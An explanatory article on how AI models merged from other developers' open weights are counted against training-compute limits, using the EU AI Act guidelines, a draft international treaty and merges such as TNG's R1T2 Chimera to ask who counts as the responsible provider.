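# Who is responsible for an AI model merged from other developers' released weights under a compute limit

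## What is a merged model, and why does it raise a question of responsibility?

A merged model is an AI model made by combining the weights of two or more existing models, with little or no further training. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers inside a neural network. A large language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them gradually until the model predicts text well. Some developers keep their weights secret. Others publish them as open weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. The merging party is the person, company or body that combines the published "parent" models. It usually needs nothing from the original developers beyond the licence they attached, and may never have been in touch with them.

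This becomes a legal problem when legal rules depend on the amount of computation used in training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has covered. A compute limit is a legal rule that prohibits training above a stated number of FLOP, or subjects it to approval or extra duties. The best-known examples impose duties rather than prohibit training. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains that the EU AI Act imposes additional requirements on general-purpose models from 10^25 FLOP, and that a 2023 United States executive order set reporting duties at 10^26. President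 Trump has since revoked the order. No international compute limit is in force.

Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, but that is hard to know before the model exists. They use compute as a proxy because a model's error falls fairly smoothly as its developer increases compute, data and parameters together. The journal article also lists compute's practical advantages: a developer cannot train without it, an official can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

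But compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. Abilities sometimes jump, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) can add a good deal of ability for little compute, and better algorithms for language models have had the same effect as doubling the compute budget roughly every nine months. The article therefore recommends treating a compute threshold as a filter that prompts a closer look. Merging makes compute an even less reliable measure of ability, since it can produce a more capable model with practically no computation, and Harned lists it among the techniques that make a model's training compute hard to determine.

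### Averaging, and what it costs

The simplest way to merge is to average. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, give the formula for two parents:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the full lists of the two parents' weights, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each parent contributes. At λ = 0.5, every weight of the merged model is the average of the parents' weights in the same position.

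Merging two models this way takes three operations per weight, two multiplications and one addition. For two models of 70 billion parameters, that makes 3 × 7×10^10, or about 2×10^11 operations. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is nearly five trillion times as large. According to *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025), the original training of a large language model takes between 10^13 and 10^15 operations per weight.

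Most of the fancier recipes are variations on this. In "task arithmetic" the merging party subtracts the weights of the model from which both parents descend, the base model, and adds the differences back in chosen proportions:

θ_new = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base)

If λ₁ and λ₂ add up to one, the base cancels out and the result is the weighted average again. Other methods discard the smallest changes, or drop changes at random and enlarge the rest, so that the parents interfere less with each other. All of these methods take far less compute than training. The money and time go into trying many mixtures and testing each one.

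### Why the parents usually share a base model

Averaging the weights of two arbitrary models normally produces a useless model. The units inside a neural network have no natural order, so swapping two of them, together with their connections, doesn't change how the network behaves. Two developers who start from different random weights can therefore end up with models that do similar things using units in different positions, and averaging position by position then blends unrelated weights.

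Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this problem, because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little and leaves the layout alone. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls a shared starting point the most important factor in whether merging works. It explains that fine-tuned models stay in the same region of low loss, the measure of a model's error, as their base, so the points between them tend to have low loss too. Training from separate random starts leads to regions with no such direct path between them. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) likewise finds that existing methods overwhelmingly assume the same starting weights and architecture. The units of two unrelated models can be matched up before averaging, and *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) treats that step as necessary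 for models with different bases, but it works only with descendants of a common base.

Two parent models may come from companies in different countries that have never dealt with each other, yet both may be fine-tuned from the same developer's base model. That developer will usually have done most of the computing, since fine-tuning takes far less compute than the initial training. The question of responsibility for a typical merge therefore involves the base model's developer, the par
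ents' developers and the merging party, any of whom may have had no contact with the others.

There are ways to combine models without a common base, and they fit the word "merge" less well:

- Routing leaves the models whole and sends each question to whichever suits it. A related arrangement feeds the answers of several models to another one. Harned describes a system of six open models, linked in this way, that beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one automated test of chat quality.
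- Joining layers means stacking slices of different networks on top of each other. Akiba and colleagues note that this does not require a shared ancestor. It is fragile: when they stacked layers by a standard recipe, without searching for a good order, the result got none of their test problems right.
- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It works across any two designs, but it is real training and uses real compute.

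### Three merges

TNG Technology Consulting, a company in Munich, released DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera in July 2025. According to TNG (2025), its three parents are R1-0528, R1 and V3-0324, all open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The parents share a 671-billion-parameter design in which each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, and the network activates only a few of them for each piece of text. VentureBeat reported that TNG built R1T2 without further fine-tuning or retraining.

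Klagges and colleagues at TNG had already used this method to build R1T, a predecessor with two parents. They treat the model as a collection of some 92,000 blocks of weights and can set the mixture for each block separately. For R1T, they took the switchable experts entirely from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. Every weight in R1T is therefore copied from one parent or the other rather than averaged, so a legal definition of merging that mentioned only averages would not cover it. According to TNG (2025), building R1T took less than one hour of processor time. R1T2 has a third parent and a finer mixture, but building it presumably took processor time of the same order.

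According to its model card, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera*, R1T2 beat two of its parents, V3-0324 and R1, on two tests but scored below the newest, R1-0528. On AIME-24, an American mathematics competition, it reached 82.3 per cent, against 59.4 for V3-0324, 79.8 for R1 and 91.4 for R1-0528. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, it reached 77.9, against 68.4, 71.5 and 81.0. TNG's announcement also puts R1T2 clearly ahead of R1 on the 2025 competition problems, but the model card lists both at 70.0. The gain was mainly in speed, as R1T2 runs more than twice as fast as R1-0528. By December 2025, TNG (2025) had counted over one trillion tokens, or word fragments, served with its Chimera models. TNG is based in Germany and DeepSeek, which developed the parent models, in China.

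The experiments with R1 and V3-0324 also bear on what an original developer could foresee. Klagges and colleagues varied the mixture gradually and found no broken models. General ability changed smoothly. However, R1 marks off its written reasoning before it answers and V3-0324 does not, and the merged models switched to R1's behaviour almost at once when its share passed 50.4 per cent.

A Thai merge from the same year has a more complicated ancestry. In *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that reasons like DeepSeek's R1 and answers in good Thai. They worked at SCB 10X in Bangkok and started from their own Typhoon2 70B, a Thai model built on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They could not average Typhoon2's weights with R1's because the two models have different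 architectures. But DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into a Llama model the same size as Typhoon2 by training it on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them reasoning traces from R1. This model and Typhoon2 had a common base, so the team merged them.

They first fine-tuned Typhoon2 on about 24,000 examples to make its internal workings more like those of the other parent, the DeepSeek model. Then they merged the two. The DeepSeek model contributed 75 per cent of the merged weights in the first two thirds of the layers, and its share then fell to 12.5 per cent by the last layer. Their budget of $120 covered four H100 chips for 15 hours. At an H100's top speed of about 10^15 operations per second, that is at most about 2×10^20 FLOP, or 0.02 per cent of a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

 

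The merged model averaged 76.5 over twelve scores, against 54.0 for Typhoon2 and 67.8 for the DeepSeek distillation. One of the twelve only measures whether a model writes out its reasoning in the expected format, which Typhoon2 never does. Without that score, the merged model averages roughly 74, Typhoon2 59 and the distillation 66, so the gaps are smaller but the order is the same. A direct merge without the preparatory fine-tuning averaged 63.9, below the DeepSeek distillation. Typhoon2 was itself partly a merge. *Typhoon 2* (2024) describes how its makers combined their Thai model with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The countries involved are Thailand, China and the United States.

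Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, used an evolutionary algorithm to choose how to merge three models with 7 billion parameters each. One model was for Japanese and two were for mathematics, and all three were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI. The algorithm generated a mixture, tested it on 1,069 mathematics problems in Japanese, and used the score to generate better ones, for 1,000 rounds. On a separate set of 250 problems, the three models individually scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent. The best model made by merging only their weights scored 52.0 per cent, and a version that also stacked layers scored 55.2. Two standard merging methods, applied to the same three models without the search, scored 4.4 and 35.2.

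Most of the computation goes into the search. *MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that testing the candidates took about 4×10^18 operations, and *Model Merging* (2026) estimates that the whole procedure would take 62 days on a single consumer graphics card. Even so, 4×10^18 is only 1/250,000 of 10^24, and Mencattini and colleagues reduced the number of operations about fiftyfold by testing on fewer problems.

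The countries include at least Japan and France. The procedure works the same way wherever the parents' makers are based, and it can combine more than three parents. In a further experiment, Akiba and colleagues added eight unrelated Mistral-based models to the original three, and the eleven-parent merge still scored 40.8. Merging is also fairly common. Mencattini and colleagues counted about 30 per cent of the models on a widely used public ranking of open models as merges.

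### The example of A, B, C and D

An invented case makes the legal answers easier to compare. Suppose the compute limit is 10^24 FLOP and four developers are each in a different state. Developer A trains a base model and publishes its weights. B and C each download it, train it further and publish the results. D downloads both of their models and averages the weights.

| Party | What it does | Compute it spends | Compute behind the model it releases |
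|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the first state | Trains the base model | 8.5×10^23 FLOP | 8.5×10^23 FLOP |
| B, in the second state | Trains A's model further | 0.9×10^23 FLOP | 9.4×10^23 FLOP |
| C, in the third state | Trains A's model further | 0.9×10^23 FLOP | 9.4×10^23 FLOP |
| D, in the fourth state | Averages B's and C's models | About 2×10^11 operations, if the models have 70 billion parameters | Depends on the counting rule |

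A, B and C each kept every model they released under the limit. But the training that went into D's model totals 1.03×10^24 FLOP, and whether that puts D's model over the limit depends on how the law counts compute.

If it does, D is the obvious one to hold responsible, because D made the model, even though it trained nothing. B and C supplied the parents, perhaps without knowing of each other or of D. A did more than four fifths of the computing and may not have known what others would build on its work. The four home states might also be responsible, either for what they did themselves or for what they failed to prevent on their territory. If the four developers had planned the releases together, the law might treat them as a single developer that had split one training effort into parts.

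## How much training compute does a merged model count as having?

Developer D's model can count as having almost no training compute, slightly more than the limit of 10^24 FLOP, or nearly twice the limit, depending only on how much of the earlier training the counting rule assigns to the merged model.

The simplest rule counts only the compute D used. Averaging takes so few operations that D's model would stay under any plausible legal limit. But if duties apply to releasing a model above the limit, a developer could easily avoid them by averaging two late versions of a huge model and releasing the result, which would count as having almost no training compute.

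If the parents' training counts as well, the law has to deal with the base model they share. Write C₀ for the compute that went into the base, and u₁ to uₙ for what the developers of the n parents each added. Then:

Deduplicated count = C₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Summed count = n × C₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The deduplicated count includes A's training once. The summed count adds the parents' totals, so it includes A's training once for every parent. A legislator could also count only the total of the merged model's largest parent.

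| Counting rule | Calculation for D's model | Result in FLOP | Against a limit of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merge alone | 3 × 70 billion | About 2×10^11 | Far below |
| Largest parent | 8.5×10^23 + 0.9×10^23 | 9.4×10^23 | 6 per cent below |
| Deduplicated count | 8.5×10^23 + 0.9×10^23 + 0.9×10^23 | 1.03×10^24 | 3 per cent above |
| Summed count | 9.4×10^23 + 9.4×10^23 | 1.88×10^24 | 88 per cent above |

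The last two rows differ by (n − 1) × C₀, because the summed count includes the base model's training compute once more for each parent after the first. The difference grows with the number of parents, even when they added almost no compute of their own. For the three-parent merge by Akiba and colleagues, the summed count would include Mistral-7B's training compute three times.

Repeated merging makes this worse. Suppose someone merges D's model with B's. The summed count rises to 2.82×10^24, although nobody has trained anything since B and C released their models, while the deduplicated count stays at 1.03×10^24. This is realistic, since Typhoon2 was already partly a merge when the Thai team merged it again. The summed count is easier to calculate, however, because the merging party needs only each parent's total and doesn't have to work out which model descends from which.

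Neither count depends on the proportions of the mixture. If D took 99 per cent of B's model and 1 per cent of C's, all of C's 0.9×10^23 FLOP would still count. Under the apparently fairer method of scaling each parent's total by its share, a merge of parents under the limit would always be under it too, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member. Ability doesn't closely track the shares either. When Klagges and colleagues blended R1 into V3-0324, R1's way of marking off its reasoning appeared abruptly, near the halfway point.

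### What the European Union counts

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model lacks such abilities. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold.

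The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers how to count training compute for a merged model. Under paragraph 121, when someone creates a model by merging or averaging weights, "the training compute used to train the combined model weights should be included". The same paragraph covers other ways of integrating existing weights, such as starting a new training run from them. In the EU, B's model therefore counts as having 9.4×10^23 FLOP of training compute, even though B used only a tenth of that. The wording also seems to cover R1T, whose weights TNG copied from one parent or the other without averaging any.

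That rules out counting the merge alone, but the Commission doesn't say whether a shared base counts once or once per parent. Counting it once seems the better reading. The Act measures the amount of computation used for training, and A performed its operations once, however many descendants of its model D downloads. The general rule in paragraph 119, that providers should account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, also fits this reading, because it concerns which operations to include and gives no reason to include any of them twice. Still, a provider who added the parents' totals could also claim to have followed paragraph 121, and a cautious lawyer might recommend adding them.

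The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they matter a good deal in practice, because the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The Commission's download page still listed the July 2025 documents in August 2026.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. D's model, at about 10^24 FLOP, falls between this threshold and the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The Commission would presumably count the compute A, B and C used, since their updates gave the merged model's weights their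 values. But paragraph 121, which covers merging, doesn't settle this because it concerns the cumulative measure for the 10^25 threshold.

#### Distillation, searches and synthetic data

A merging party does not have to count the compute used to train a model from which one of the parents was distilled. (The Commission confusingly calls the teacher in distillation a "parent model".) One of the two parents in the Thai merge was a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The compute used to train the Llama base and to train it further on those outputs counts, but the compute used to train R1 doesn't, even though the merged model's reasoning style comes from R1. Two developers who draw on the same powerful model can therefore have very different totals, depending on whether they copied its weights or trained on its outputs.

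The provider needn't count the compute DeepSeek used to generate the outputs if those outputs are publicly accessible. For model-generated training data that aren't public, it must count the operations that generated them, including those for samples it threw away.

The compute used in an evolutionary search for a good mixture probably counts too. The Commission exempts purely diagnostic evaluations, but in the search by Akiba and colleagues, test scores determined which mixtures were kept, so the testing improved the final model. However, the search used too little compute to change a rounded total near 10^24.

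#### How exact the count has to be

D has no access to A's computers and must estimate. The European Commission accepts a standard approximation for large language models that use all their parameters on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In this formula, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With 70 billion parameters, 8.5×10^23 FLOP corresponds to about two trillion tokens for A's base, and the 0.9×10^23 FLOP for each of B and C corresponds to roughly 210 billion more. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, but the number of tokens has to come from the developers.

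The other accepted method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. A's training would take 1,000 H100 chips about 20 days at half their top speed. D cannot get those figures from a file of weights.

The EU lets providers use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. If D's true deduplicated count is 1.03×10^24, its 3 per cent excess over the invented limit is well within that margin. With the same tolerance applied to that limit, D could honestly report as little as 7.9×10^23 and appear to comply. The summed count would exceed the limit even at its lowest acceptable estimate, about 1.45×10^24. The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, and providers must document their assumptions, so D isn't entitled to pick the most convenient number.

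### The case for counting a shared base once

The Commission left this point open, although it had advice on it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends the deduplicated count. For models trained on different data and then merged, this means counting any shared base once and adding the compute unique to each parent. For checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in a single training run, it means counting only the compute added from one to the next. The study's recommendations don't represent the Commission's position.

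They start by presuming that all computation directly contributing to parameter updates in the final model counts. Merging produces a new set of parameters, so the parents' training qualifies. But they think adding up the parents' full totals overstates what a merge achieves, because ability grows less than proportionally with compute. They also worry that a summed count would discourage a useful technique. Some large developers routinely merge parallel branches of their own training, and summing would raise their totals for a step that takes almost no compute.

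Their advice on related techniques is different. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model (the design with many parallel blocks that DeepSeek uses) starting from existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the training compute of the largest one. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP when combined, rather than the 10^26 FLOP they add up to. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They knew of no evidence that this would become common, and suggest that regulators return to adding up the compute if it does.

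Some merges are hard to classify under this distinction. R1T, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing weights, so it could be called either a merge or a new model built from old parts. For D's model, the label would decide whether it exceeds the limit, because it counts as 1.03×10^24 FLOP as a merge but 9.4×10^23 under the largest-parent rule. The Commission avoided this difficulty by covering both techniques in one paragraph and including the parents' compute either way.

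The largest-parent rule looks too generous for merges. A merge can far outscore its strongest parent, as the best one by Akiba and colleagues did. The rule also puts no limit on the total compute used to train a merge's parents. Suppose the base took 5×10^23 FLOP and ten developers each added 4.9×10^23. Each parent would count as 9.9×10^23, just under the limit, and so would a merge of all ten, even though 5.4×10^24 FLOP of training went into it. It's uncertain whether ten models trained that far from their base would still average well, but a counting rule shouldn't depend on merging techniques staying weak.

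To spare providers paperwork, Erben and colleagues also propose letting them skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. B's and C's contributions are 1.8×10^23 out of 1.03×10^24, or 17.5 per cent. If D could leave them out, only A's 8.5×10^23 would count and the model would be under the limit. The rule suits the thresholds Erben and colleagues had in mind, which are a factor of ten apart, but it would work badly for a hard limit that developers deliberately stay just below.

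The study's comparison of estimation methods shows the same weakness. Across 23 estimates, the hardware-based and parameter-based figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The researchers would require both figures and combine them, using the geometric mean according to the main text but the harmonic mean according to the annex. Either mean would reduce the disagreement, but not to anywhere near 3 per cent.

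### The count for R1T2 Chimera

The choice between the two counts determines whether TNG's R1T2 Chimera exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The compute figures are outside estimates. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of R1's compute went into post-training, the stage after the initial large run. That leaves about 3.2×10^24 FLOP for the V3 base model and 0.8×10^24 for the post-training that turned it into R1.

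All three of R1T2's parents descend from the V3 base. V3-0324 must have at least the base's 3.2×10^24 behind it. For R1-0528, the newer version of R1, a reasonable assumption is at least as much as R1. The summed count is then:

3.2×10^24 + 4×10^24 + 4×10^24 ≈ 1.1×10^25 FLOP

That is just above the EU line, although each parent is well below it.

The deduplicated count is 4×10^24 FLOP for the base and R1's additional training, plus whatever V3-0324 and R1-0528 added. If each of them added as much as R1 did, the total is 5.6×10^24, about half the summed count. To reach 10^25, the two updates together would have needed 6×10^24 FLOP, one and a half times R1's entire training including the base, which seems unlikely. So R1T2 is probably well below the 10^25 threshold if the base counts once, and slightly above it if the base counts three times. Even the summed count is close enough to the threshold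 that a provider using the 30 per cent margin could estimate 8.6×10^24 in good faith.

Under the summed count, R1T2 would be presumed to be among the most advanced models and R1-0528 would not, even though R1-0528 scored higher on both tests in R1T2's model card. TNG could use those scores to contest the presumption, but reviewing the challenge would be a poor use of a regulator's time. The scores also support the study's view that adding the source models' full compute totals exaggerates what merging achieves.

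The 10^25 threshold may change. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, about nine times R1T2's summed count, so that regulators can concentrate on the few most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission hadn't committed to one, and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Raising the threshold that far would settle R1T2's case, but merges of larger models would soon raise the same question.

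### Limits on training runs

An international compute limit might not attach to models at all. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, have drafted a treaty to prevent AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It has no legal force. States would promise to ban each "training run" above a certain size, and the draft has three thresholds:

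- Above 10^24 FLOP, training runs are prohibited.
- For post-training runs, the prohibition begins at 10^23 FLOP. Post-training here includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a run needs advance approval and is subject to monitoring.

A, B, C and D could all comply. A's run of 8.5×10^23 FLOP is below the main limit, and B's and C's runs, at 0.9×10^23 FLOP each, are below the lower limit for post-training. All three would need approval, but D would not, because it trained nothing.

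A training run is defined as a computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based or other search or learning methods, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Plain averaging doesn't meet that definition, because D only chooses the proportions and performs one calculation, without optimising anything. The thresholds apply to runs, and the articles that set them have no equivalent of the Commission's paragraph 121 that would count the parents' compute towards the merged model. Elsewhere Scher and colleagues describe their limit in terms of "total training FLOP", which could suggest a count for the whole model, but the operative article covers individual runs.

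Evolutionary merging is more plausibly a training run. The algorithm searches for the mixture that scores best, and every new mixture changes the weights. The definition also includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", where hyperparameters are settings such as the proportions of a mixture. One could object that the search adjusts only a few proportions and leaves the parents' weights unchanged. The classification makes no practical difference at these thresholds, because the search by Akiba and colleagues took about 4×10^18 FLOP, 1/2,500 of the level at which monitoring begins. The Thai team's preparatory fine-tuning clearly was a training run, but it used at most 2×10^20 FLOP, or 1/50 of that level.

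Whether merging counts as training is the less important issue, because a merge uses too little compute to exceed a limit on training runs either way. The treaty would cover D's model only if it counted the compute from the earlier runs toward that model.

The draft's other controls would reach A, B and C more easily than D. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve each of the three runs in writing, with access to the code and data, and could refuse if they noticed that B and C were extending the same base. Chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities, but D doesn't need that much computing power to average two files. However, the draft also restricts research into methods for creating frontier models, and it defines those methods broadly enough that the restrictions might cover work on merging.

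Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a technical body could propose changes to definitions and thresholds. The obvious change would be to use the deduplicated count for any model made from existing weights. But with a limit of 10^24, that would also prohibit merges of many models already in circulation. R1T2 would have four to six times the permitted compute, even though the party that merged it trained nothing and its parents would remain lawful to use because DeepSeek trained them before the treaty. States would have to either exempt merges of older models, which would leave many powerful parents outside the limit, or ban an operation that anyone with the files can carry out on an ordinary computer.

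## Does the party that merges the models answer?

There is a strong case for holding D, the party that merged the models, responsible for the result. D chose the parents and their proportions, and the merged model would not exist if D hadn't made it. D also knows which models it downloaded and is the first party able to test the merge. Testing matters because a merge can behave in ways its parents don't. For example, nobody could have located the abrupt switch in behavior in TNG's blends of R1 and V3-0324 by testing either parent alone.

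D's knowledge has limits, though. D can read B's and C's model cards, but often can't tell what data they trained on. Testing a model on competition mathematics is easy, but finding out whether it would help someone build a biological weapon takes expertise that few merging parties have.

### The EU's tests for a provider

The EU AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning the party that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, and regards the uploader, not the repository's owner, as the provider. This applies even if the model is free, and wherever the uploader is based. TNG assembled R1T2 and uploaded it under its own name, so on this definition alone TNG looks like the provider.

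The Commission applies a separate test to downstream modifiers, which are parties other than the original provider that change a released model. A modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a difference if the modifier used more than a third as much compute as was used to train the original model.

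It matters who merges the models. If DeepSeek had merged R1 and V3-0324 itself, the Commission would probably treat the result as a later stage of the same model, because it counts everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. TNG merged the same files as an outsider, so the modifier test applies.

It isn't settled whether the modifier test covers merges, because the test assumes one original model and D has two. The legal literature doesn't help much. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* ranks ways of customising a model, from prompting up to distillation, but doesn't include merging. Hacker and Holweg do think that a model developed by a different entity will generally count as new, which would make D a provider without any need to calculate compute.

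### Applying the one-third rule to a merge

If the Commission treats B's model as the original, D would need to have used more than about 3.1×10^23 FLOP, because B's model took 9.4×10^23 FLOP to produce. How much D used depends on what counts as the modification.

| What counts as the modification | Compute in FLOP | Share of B's total | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's averaging | About 2×10^11 | Practically zero | No |
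| The averaging and C's own further training | 0.9×10^23 | 10 per cent | No |
| The averaging and all the training behind C's model | 9.4×10^23 | 100 per cent | Yes |

On the narrow reading, the modification is only the averaging. The wording of the guidelines favours this reading, because the European Commission refers to compute "used for the modification", and D used none of C's compute. The reasons for the rule also support it, because the Commission expects a modifier who passes the one-third mark to have trained on a lot of data, so it makes sense to require a copyright policy and a summary of that data.

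The wide reading also counts the training behind the weights that D brought in from C. The Commission's annex includes the parents' training in the merged model's total, and it would be odd to count C's training toward the model but not toward the change. Even so, this reading makes D a provider only if A's base training counts a second time, as part of C's model. B's model already includes that training, so the second row of the table seems fairer.

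That result would change if D merged five models like B's and C's, because the four added to the original would bring in 3.6×10^23 FLOP of their own, or 38 per cent. R1T2 is also close to the threshold. V3-0324 and R1-0528 together come to 40 per cent of R1's total if each added as much training as R1 did, and 20 per cent if each added half as much. On this reading, TNG's status would depend on training figures that it could only guess at.

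The one-third mark is only an indication, however, and the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly. The best merge by Akiba and colleagues far outscored its strongest parent, which looks like a significant change in capability even though the search used very little compute. But the European Commission's FAQ sets a stricter condition than its guidelines, under which modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. A merging party that read only the FAQ would probably conclude that it had no obligations as a provider.

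#### When the original's compute is unknown

Under the guidelines, a modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it compares its own compute with a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

These substitutes make no difference on the narrow reading, since averaging uses far less compute than either. On the wide reading, D's status could oddly depend on whether B publishes its compute. Suppose C publishes its compute and B doesn't. C's own 0.9×10^23 FLOP is below a third of B's true total but nearly three times the substitute, so D would be a provider unless B published its figure.

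#### If D is below the line

The Commission doesn't say who is responsible for a modified model when the modifier stays under the compute limit. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider probably stays responsible, even though it didn't make the change and the modifier has no duty to tell it anything. With a merge, it isn't clear which original provider that would be. Orrick also points out that the guidelines don't say whether a series of small modifications counts together toward the limit, which matters for models that people merge repeatedly.

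Orrick sees an exception for a modifier that releases the model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with Article 25 of the Act, under which a company that puts its brand on someone else's high-risk AI system takes over the provider's duties. They reason that a company that benefits from trust in its name should also accept the responsibility. A company could avoid this by choosing an invented name that doesn't suggest it helped develop the model. TNG included its own name when it called its model DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera.

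This seems the best ground for treating a merging party as the provider. It follows the Act's definition and doesn't require anyone to decide which parent was the original. The Commission hasn't adopted it for merges, though, and a company that relied on the one-third rule would have a respectable defence.

A provider by modification usually has fairly light duties. According to the guidelines, its documentation only has to describe the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary only have to cover the data used for the modification. For D, that might mean a page naming the two parent models and their proportions in the merge. On the wide reading, D might also have to summarise C's training data, which D has probably never seen.

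### Merges that cross 10^25

The duties are much heavier for models with systemic risk, and the Commission changed its approach to these models. If every figure in the example were ten times larger, B's and C's models would have 9.4×10^24 FLOP each, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. D's merge would have 1.03×10^25, above it, if A's base were counted once.

Under the draft guidelines that the Commission put out for consultation in April 2025, a downstream party could take on the systemic-risk duties even if the original model had no systemic risk. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* explains that this applied if the party knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the total compute used to train and modify the model exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. The party would then have had to carry out a new risk assessment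 of the model. Hacker and Holweg, commenting on the draft, approved of this rule because it stopped developers from avoiding the duties by dividing the work among several parties.

The final guidelines don't contain it. Section 3.2.2 now covers only a modifier who starts from a model already classed as having systemic risk. B's and C's models aren't classed that way, so the section doesn't apply to D. The section gives no reason for the change.

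D's model is probably still presumed to have systemic risk under Article 51(2) of the Act. That provision presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP, with no exception for models assembled from smaller ones. Guidelines can't amend the Act, even if the European Commission meant to exempt such modifiers when it dropped the rule, as one could argue. The Commission also still lists the 10^25 threshold as a reason to notify it, separately from the modification of a systemic-risk model, and the parents' compute counts under the annex to the guidelines.

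That doesn't settle whether D has any duties, because they fall on the provider. If the one-third rule means D isn't the provider, nobody has to assess a model that the Act presumes to be among the most advanced. A, B and C would have no systemic-risk duties for their own models, because those are all below the threshold. A court would have good reason to avoid that result by treating D as the provider under the ordinary definition, but no court has yet had to decide.

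If D is the provider, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The drafters had in mind large training runs, which developers plan and budget for well in advance. D could cross the threshold in an afternoon and learn about it only later, when adding up other developers' compute figures. D would also have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity, though it's hard to see what protecting the weights would mean for a model that anyone can download.

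### Commercial activity, open source and TNG's notice

A merging party is a provider only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. A consultancy that publishes a free model under its own name is probably acting commercially, and a student who uploads a weekend experiment probably isn't, but the line between them is unclear. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the drafters overlooked how researchers publish models alongside scientific papers, and that those who do may be liable under the Act.

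Under the open-source exemptions, a merging party that counts as a provider needn't write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and if it is outside the EU it needn't appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content. For the exemptions to apply, the European Commission requires that the licence let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, that the weights and usage information be public, and that access be free of charge.

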